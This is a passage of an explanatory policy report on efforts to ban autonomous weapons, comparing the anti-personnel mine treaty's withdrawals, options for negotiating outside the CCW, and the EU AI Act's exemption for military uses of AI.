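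A weapons ban can lose members after it is agreed, as the ban on anti-personnel mines has. In 1997, after talks under the CCW had produced only limited restrictions, a group of governments led by Canada wrote a separate treaty banning these mines. More than 160 states joined, and they destroyed over 55 million stored mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five members that border Russia left: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine also wanted to leave, but under the treaty a state at war remains bound until the war ends. In 2025 it instead declared its obligations suspended, which the treaty does not provide for.

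Five of the more than 160 states in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines have left it. The treaty has not collapsed, but the departures are bad news for a ban on autonomous weapons because the states that left had the most reason to expect a war. A ban on software would also be easier to reverse. Finland had destroyed about a million mines and now has to make or buy new ones, while a state that left a treaty on autonomous weapons could load the forbidden program onto drones it already owned, perhaps on the same day.

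### A treaty made somewhere else

The landmine treaty is also a precedent for getting round Russia's veto. In 2024, *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* argued for moving to a more inclusive forum, free of what it called abuse of the CCW's consensus rule. A group of willing states could write their own treaty, as they did on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Or they could use the General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, and the Assembly adopted it a few days later. The 163 states that backed October's resolution would be far more than enough to adopt a treaty there if they all voted for it.

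Russia says taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, and Britain calls the CCW uniquely suited to it. Both have an interest in keeping the talks where they hold a veto, but there is reason to worry that important states would not join a treaty negotiated elsewhere. In 2017, a General Assembly conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons with 122 votes, and no nuclear-armed state has signed it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, the United States, Israel and Turkey would leave out many of the countries whose weapons prompted the talks.

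A treaty might still affect countries that don't join it. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but for long periods it restricted its use of mines, partly because its allies had given them up. Members could also refuse to buy autonomous weapons or to let anyone ship them through their ports. This would hurt small makers that need foreign customers much more than it would hurt Russia, which builds mainly for its own army.

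The November compromise makes an early move less likely, since governments that want a treaty can now be told to wait for 2028. A protocol adopted then would still take time to enter into force. The laser protocol took almost three years from adoption, and the landmine treaty took a little over 17 months. At the laser protocol's pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would not bind any state until the second half of 2031, and then only those that had ratified it.

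### Rules for companies and rules for armies

National or European rules govern language models. These rules apply mostly to companies, and a regulator with no models of its own can enforce them. In Geneva, by contrast, the governments writing the rules for autonomous weapons also buy and use the weapons.

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed example. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, and those with the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The September report includes no penalties, although courts can imprison individual commanders under the laws of war, which they cannot do to executives under the AI Act.

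The EU AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", a general-purpose model that a company sells to banks and hospitals stays within the Act even if an army also buys it, though the army's use of it is exempt. Recognition software made only for attack drones is outside the Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a similar exception for defence, and a side event listed by UNODA compared the two laws during the September talks.

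The Act forbids police in the EU to search live video of public places for faces, except for a few serious purposes, and even then they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Because of the exception for military use, an army drone could search the same places for someone's face in order to kill them without needing approval under the Act. IHL would apply in a war and human rights law in peacetime, but neither requires approval from anyone outside the chain of command.

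Premise 6, that few rules bind such weapons, is therefore partly right. International humanitarian law binds them, and breaking it can be a war crime. But they have nothing like the product rules for language models, which require a developer to test and document a system before anyone is hurt. Those product rules stop applying when a language model becomes part of a weapon made only for armies, which makes the contrast weaker.

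The EU left armies out of its AI Act partly because its members wish to run their own defence and partly because, according to the Act's preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The states that could add to that law have given themselves until 2028 to produce a text.
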